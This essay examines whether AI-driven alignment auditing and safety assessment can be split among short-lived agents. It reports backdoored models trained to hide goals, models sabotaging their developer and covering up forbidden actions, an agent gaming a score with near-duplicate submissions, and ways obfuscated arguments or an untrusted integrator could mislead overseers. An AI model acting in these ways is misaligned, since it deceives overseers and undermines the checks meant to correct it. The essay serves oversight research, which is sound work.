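Pooling might have helped because more attempts give more chances to be right. If the investigations were independent, and the agent that pooled them always recognised a correct answer, pooling four would succeed 43 per cent of the time and pooling twenty would succeed 94 per cent. Pooling might also have combined incomplete findings into an answer that no single agent had reached. If one agent reports bottled water and another reports chocolate, a reader of both reports can look for what the habits have in common. The two success rates alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

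Both sides can use this result. Optimists can point out that success more than tripled even though no investigator saw the others' full work. Accumulated context can also worsen fixation, because an agent that has spent hours on bottled water has a context full of it. A fresh agent may look elsewhere. Anthropic also noted that its agents had trouble keeping track of where they were in a long investigation, a problem human auditors generally don't have.

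Sceptics can reply that every agent received the whole challenge, so this was closer to running whole projects in parallel than to splitting one project into small tasks. The improvement came from a stage at which one process had all the findings, and even then the pooled investigation failed more often than it succeeded. It also used far more computing than a single investigation, so a fairer comparison would give one agent the same total budget and let it continue. Anthropic had also developed the agents on the same challenge it used to test them, so either rate might be lower for a hidden goal it hadn't used in development.

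Anthropic built two other agents for narrower jobs. One received a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and wrote a test to measure it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The tasks differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference between 88 and 13 per cent is what one would expect if the hard part of an investigation is working out what to look for.

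The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looked for anything worrying. It found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. Anthropic's Petri tool has since automated more of this process, from simulating a situation to picking out the most interesting transcripts.

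### Evidence that agents collect but don't use

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise much larger in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. As it worked, it kept a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. At the end it could submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

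The agent succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this above 50 per cent. They used a helper model to write a varied set of prompts, collected the target model's replies, and returned everything to the agent, without looking inside the target model. The agent could steer the helper with a short hint. This work splits well because the helper needed very little context and the agent kept track of the investigation.

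One of the hidden behaviours shows why somebody has to keep track of findings across tasks. The model praised Anthropic's researchers enthusiastically and treated everyone else normally. A worker who saw only a reply to an Anthropic researcher might think the model was a little effusive, and a worker who saw only a reply to someone else would notice nothing. Finding the flaw requires comparing the two kinds of reply.

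However, agents sometimes failed even when they had seen the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's output, read by itself, often contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour, even when giving the agent that tool didn't improve its results. Some agents used a good tool five or ten times and then went back to conversation, some followed false leads, and others saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. These agents had the whole investigation available to them, so splitting can't explain their failures. Giving an agent more context therefore doesn't ensure that it will draw the right conclusion.

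Better tools may reduce how much an agent has to hold in mind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in writing, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Agents with this tool did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model from beginning to end, and could succeed even without access to that model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

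Such descriptions could especially help a relay, because sentences are much more useful in a session's notes than a list of several thousand numbers. But a description that reads well may still be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods.

People can also connect the findings from separate instances themselves. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, without accusing two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

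### Does the subject need context, or do the methods?

If networks really store unrelated ideas entangled with each other, a worker can't understand one piece without the rest, however good the tools are. If the ideas only look entangled because the tools are poor, better tools should make more of the work divisible.

Cammarata blames the tools. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read out. The circuit became the standard illustration of *superposition*, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts together because they run out of neurons. When Cammarata returned to the circuit years later, it became clear that no later neuron read that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there.

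Cammarata also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the improved version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

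Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases. The "John" neuron helps with two unrelated facts but adds the same word for both.

These results support splitting the first half of the 2023 plan into small tasks. If most neurons have one main function, thousands of short-lived instances can describe them separately, and the descriptions will mostly be true wherever the neurons appear. But in the case of the car and the dogs, two experts misread a circuit because they hadn't established what later neurons did with it, and their reading influenced the field for years. A worker who sees one fragment of a circuit could easily make the same mistake.

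Explaining how neurons act together is a different job from describing each one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. Suppose fifty neurons help a model recall that Paris is the capital of France, and fifty workers each switch off a different one. The model keeps answering correctly, so every worker reports that their neuron makes no difference. Each report is accurate, but a coordinator who added them up would wrongly conclude that none of the fifty matters.

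Many neurons also act together. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. That left 320 active neurons in each layer for each token. Describing 320 neurons is a manageable list of tasks, but they form 51,040 pairs, not counting larger groups or connections between layers. Most pairs probably don't interact in any interesting way, but someone still has to find the ones that do.

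Larger models may make this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Within each family of models that use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of them. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

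Networks also have parts other than neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need a set of tools, including a separate one for attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. In reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some results probably do.

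Investigators can avoid explaining the whole network by looking only at what has changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. The comparison splits easily into small tasks because a worker can check one neuron at a time, and only the few that changed most need to be considered together. The method requires an earlier version of the model that people already trust, or at least understand.

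In the same work, Shone and Dunlap tested methods developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the model's answers alone are not enough to judge the result. A worker whose only task was to ask the model about cyberattacks and mark its answers would report success.

Some leading interpretability teams have moved away from the work that splits best into small tasks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable components, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

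One reason for Anthropic's change is that its models, like others, have done things such as attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. People want to know why, and Lindsey says the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which circumstances influenced it. An instance can hardly explain a cover-up without knowing about the whole episode, including what the model was trying to hide, though it can describe a neuron without that context.

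Researchers have begun to measure whether AI can do such investigations. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark based on a real incident in which OpenAI agents used a message board on an obscure German wiki. A model receives the logs and writes its own report, which the researchers compare with 38 core findings from the human investigation. Checking those findings would be easy to split into small tasks once someone had listed them, but the model has to notice them first.

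AuditBench would allow a cleaner test of how much context an investigation needs, because its agent already writes down its observations and suspicions. Researchers could run one agent without interruption and replace another every twenty turns with a fresh session that sees only the log and the list of suspects. If both setups succeeded equally often on the same budget, the written record would be enough for investigations like these. If the fresh sessions did worse, researchers could also give them the full transcript. If their performance then recovered, the notes must have left out something useful, and researchers could look for what was missing.

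## Putting the pieces back together and checking the whole

Even if short-lived instances did every piece of an investigation well, someone would still have to combine the results and decide whether to rely on the conclusion. Checking each piece is not enough, because a long argument can be wrong even when almost every step anyone checks is right, and sound results can together provide much less evidence than they seem to.

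### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Experiments on *debate*, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, revealed the problem with long arguments. In debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question and break their arguments into smaller claims. They pick one claim and keep breaking it down until they reach one a human judge can settle. The judge examines only one path through the argument, so people might be able to use debate to check a tree of subtasks far too large for a person to read.

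In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could ask what the statement meant, and the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, had to answer. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the model could play this role, so withholding context can help people check work.

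They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the mistake in the argument is.

Suppose someone wants to defend a false claim, F. They choose a statement, A, that has an even chance of being true and that nobody in the debate can settle. They then claim that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Together these claims prove F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false, because logic counts "if A then F" as true whenever A is false. The same trick can defend each claim, which makes four claims, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

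If an argument depends on a thousand claims and one is false, a judge who checks fifty of them at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Asking workers how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Well-calibrated workers who can't tell which claim is false would give each one a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A coordinator who treated the chances of error as independent would then conclude that the whole argument has a 37 per cent chance of being sound, even though the false claim makes it unsound.

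In the physics debates, dishonest debaters did something similar in ordinary language, choosing subclaims that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had around thirty steps before even half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final step to side with the honest debater. Barnes said they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so some may have been easier to find than they seemed.

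The same thing can happen in a tree of subquestions, where nobody is trying to win. Barnes pointed out that a decomposition can include questions the model doesn't know how to answer. If the model answers them anyway, people can't always tell the tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. Suppose a coordinator splits up the question of whether a model is safe to release, and one subquestion is how the model behaves when it is sure nobody is watching. A worker may have no way to find out, but could still return a confident report based on tests the model can recognise as tests. If developers reward coordinators for reports that people find convincing, the coordinators may come to prefer such decompositions without meaning to deceive anyone.

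Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. If a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, checking fifty random steps will reveal an error 99.5 per cent of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust.

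### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and they repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can settle.

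In each round, Alice can predict that Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low. She gains points if his estimates for the new subclaims support her prediction and loses points if they contradict it. Later rounds count for more, so if Bob lies early and then has to tell the truth, he loses more than he gained.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and also say that one of them must be false, so he still rejects the main claim. To gain much, Alice would have to predict the errors in his estimates, and she knows no more than he does.

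Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. If Alice tells the truth, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a *stable* argument, she earns at least a certain average reward whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero without using vastly more computation than she does. The second guarantee doesn't require a stable argument, so without one the method may reject a true claim, but it still discourages false ones.

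An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can have only a small effect on its conclusion. One example in the paper is the argument that a drug works because two-thirds of studies find it effective. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, even if the studies' errors are related. But a proof with a hundred essential steps could always fail even if each step had only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, because a different step might be wrong each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for fuzzier claims.

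The theorem's bound on Bob's computing grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not how to train a model to find it.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the paper, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that split up tasks. In Barnes's view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, because the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, including any proof whose steps must all be right. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in 2020 might have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent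 lines of evidence. Irving agreed, and added that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. So the theorem makes it harder to win with a false argument, but nobody knows how many true conclusions in alignment research have stable arguments.

Attempts to train models this way have been inconclusive. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover sometimes produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was splitting. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the incentives it sets up and what models learn in training, though they acknowledge that the small models and shallow trees probably also contributed. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

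A simpler kind of debate worked better in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026). One model solved a maths problem, another criticised the solution, and a third judged the exchange. Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the accuracy gap between training with a judge alone and training with the correct answers. But the critic tried to sway the judge with capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticism. The judge read the whole exchange, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges who see only a fragment.

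Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate works only if both sides are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could collude. This seriously limits debate's usefulness to developers who use short-lived instances because they don't trust the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how developers might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. That safety case requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

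### Ten papers and one assumption

One way to make an argument stable is to support it with many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that people then need some reason to believe the pieces are independent. In alignment research, the pieces often won't be independent.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what this means for an *overall safety assessment*, a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe, based on many pieces of research. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next, so an overconfident assessment could let an unsafe model help assess its successor. They argue that this could happen even if no agent tries to sabotage the research and every individual result is correct.

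Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent and the odds start at 1 to 1, the odds rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. That leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance that the model isn't safe.

Now suppose all ten papers rest on the same assumption, such as that the model can't tell when it is being tested. The assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being false, in which case the papers show nothing and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Suppose also that the results themselves give no clue as to whether the assumption is true. The chance that the model isn't safe is then

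0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10.

The risk is about 10 per cent, a hundred times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

Even if every worker is honest about the assumption, the coordinator can underestimate the risk that it is false. When each worker allows for the 20 per cent risk, each paper alone raises the odds to only about 1.7 to 1. But a coordinator who multiplies ten such results gets a risk of just 0.4 per cent, because multiplying treats one shared risk as ten separate risks, which would be very unlikely to all come true at once.

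Ten more papers of the same kind would leave the risk at about 10 per cent. One study that reduced the chance of the assumption being false from 20 to 2 per cent would lower the risk to about 1 per cent. Varied methods would also help. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being false, the risk would be about 3 per cent. A worker who sees only one paper can report the assumption it relies on, but can't know that the other nine rely on it too.

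Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, because the agents share weights and training data. Human reviewers share biases too. Irving remarked that people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) gives an example of AI agents thinking alike. In one task, agents had to argue that AI safety researchers were absorbing opinions from Claude. Arcadia Impact repeated the task with a different Claude model, more time and a different number of agents. In both runs, agents found that part of a popular testing framework always used a Claude model. Without anyone suggesting it, they then calculated what share of the changes to the framework Claude had written, and made that their main evidence. If two teams of such agents reach the same conclusion, the second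 adds less support than a second team of unrelated researchers would.

Finding these connections is hard to split into small tasks. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose that either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and that the four possible cases are equally likely. Each paper then has an even chance of being wrong, and a worker who compares any two will find that their errors are unrelated. But the chance that all three are wrong is 25 per cent, twice what it would be if they were independent. If a coordinator gave each pair to a different worker, every worker would correctly report no link between their two papers.

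Connections between papers can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. If the next model learns to do so, all the results that rely on this assumption fail at once.

### When fuzzy pieces are still worth having

Splitting up a safety assessment doesn't remove the need for judgement. One subtask might be to decide how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to a model that is about to be released. Even if the experiment is sound and its results are clear, experts may disagree about whether the two models are similar enough. No test can settle this kind of fuzzy question, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

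Many methods that supervise work by splitting it into small pieces assume that a person can judge each piece correctly. Bowkis and colleagues consider this unrealistic for alignment research, but they think splitting is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Someone who can't say whether a model is safe may be able to say whether it seemed to recognise a particular test, or to compare how the two models acquired their behaviour. These answers narrow the disagreement, even if it is still hard to decide how much the experiment matters.

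Nobody knows how often alignment questions can be split so that the pieces are easier to judge and the final judgement is easier than the original question. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a research project that would train a model to do the splitting, asks whether aligned work on the subtasks implies an aligned answer to the whole, but its project page reports no results. Ought's experiment with film reviews is a reason for caution, because judges who saw only parts of the argument rejected more than half of the true claims.

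People also have to notice errors they don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. A worker who receives only the scores from that test cannot notice the error.

### Compressing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of results that people have to combine. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research designed to convey what a much larger collection had shown. A separate agent, seeing only these new pieces, would try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score. Bowkis and colleagues call the result a "compactification". People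 could check five informative results much more carefully than five hundred ordinary ones, and would have fewer connections to work out.

The score measures whether the short version preserves the original conclusions, not whether they are true. If all ten papers in the earlier illustration rest on the same false assumption, an agent could predict their conclusions perfectly from a compressed version that repeats it. The agent might also guess many conclusions without reading the compressed version, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the papers, so developers would need to measure how much the compressed version improves its guesses. The proposal is most promising if the new research includes experiments that let people test the shared assumption directly.

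Nobody seems to have tested the proposal yet. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It studied how agents shorten text to save context space. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, keeping only the sentences that a model judged necessary for the current question, about a quarter of the text, raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points. But for later questions about the same text, no method that chose sentences this way was detectably better than deleting sentences at random. A method that ignored the question and removed individual words beat random deletion by 12.5 points on the later questions.

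Safety assessments are likely to face this problem, because people discover new dangers after the research is finished. A summary written to answer whether a model deceives its users may leave out a detail that later turns out to show the model recognised it was being tested. The results from Yao and colleagues suggest compressing research without a particular question in mind and keeping the originals. But these results concern short texts with known answers, so they are weak evidence about a collection of research papers.

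### Does someone have to understand the whole project?

Some of the strongest arguments that a project needs one long-lived integrator, human or AI, concern connections between results. Nobody can list in advance all the connections that will matter, so a coordinator can't assign each one to a worker. Someone who has followed the project for months may remember that two apparently different tests used the same training data, or that an early failure is missing from the notes.

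If the integrator is a person, the amount of material is a problem. Arcadia Impact's runs use four to six Claude agents, last about 16 hours and produce about 200 submissions. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would take a person about fifty hours. The agents' language also becomes harder to understand as a run goes on. Knowing the project well was not enough to judge what the agents had done. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but one had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row to try to get a high score through random variation. In another run, the researcher dismissed all the work and missed stretches of real research.

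An AI integrator could read everything, but giving this role to an untrusted model raises the same problem as making it the safety lead. It could do a lot of damage with a small change. In the ten-paper example, if the integrator put the chance that the shared assumption is false at 2 per cent instead of 20, it would report a risk of about 1 per cent instead of 10. Every paper would still be accurate, and a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find no errors.

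The case against a long-lived integrator is that combining results requires a broad view, but not necessarily a long session. A single fresh session with room for 200,000 tokens could read ten papers of 15,000 tokens each and look for shared assumptions. Several sessions could do this separately, and people could investigate any disagreements. For larger projects, a relay could maintain a written register of what each result depends on. One worker would list a paper's assumptions, another would match them with those already in the register, and software would calculate the combined risk. People could inspect every entry and challenge the most important ones. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind, from research on safety cases, that uses a network of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence are related.

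The register would work only for assumptions that somebody has recognised. If the model takes something for granted, all of its copies might fail to write it down. But a long-lived copy of the same model might well miss it too, so this is a better argument for involving people or a different model than for making sessions longer. A long-lived integrator has a clear advantage only if it learns things about the project that it can't put into the register, and the interpretability investigations don't show how often that happens.

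Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them. To test the integrator question, researchers could vary the exercise by planting the same false assumption in ten papers. They could then compare how well a person, one long-running agent and a relay with a register notice that the papers don't provide independent support.

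A laboratory may be able to use different arrangements at different stages. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people set the direction of the research and assemble the safety assessment, so no AI instance needs to keep track of the whole project. As agents take over more of the work and begin to write the assessments, people would be more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Arcadia Impact's researchers were already close to that position after a single 16-hour run.
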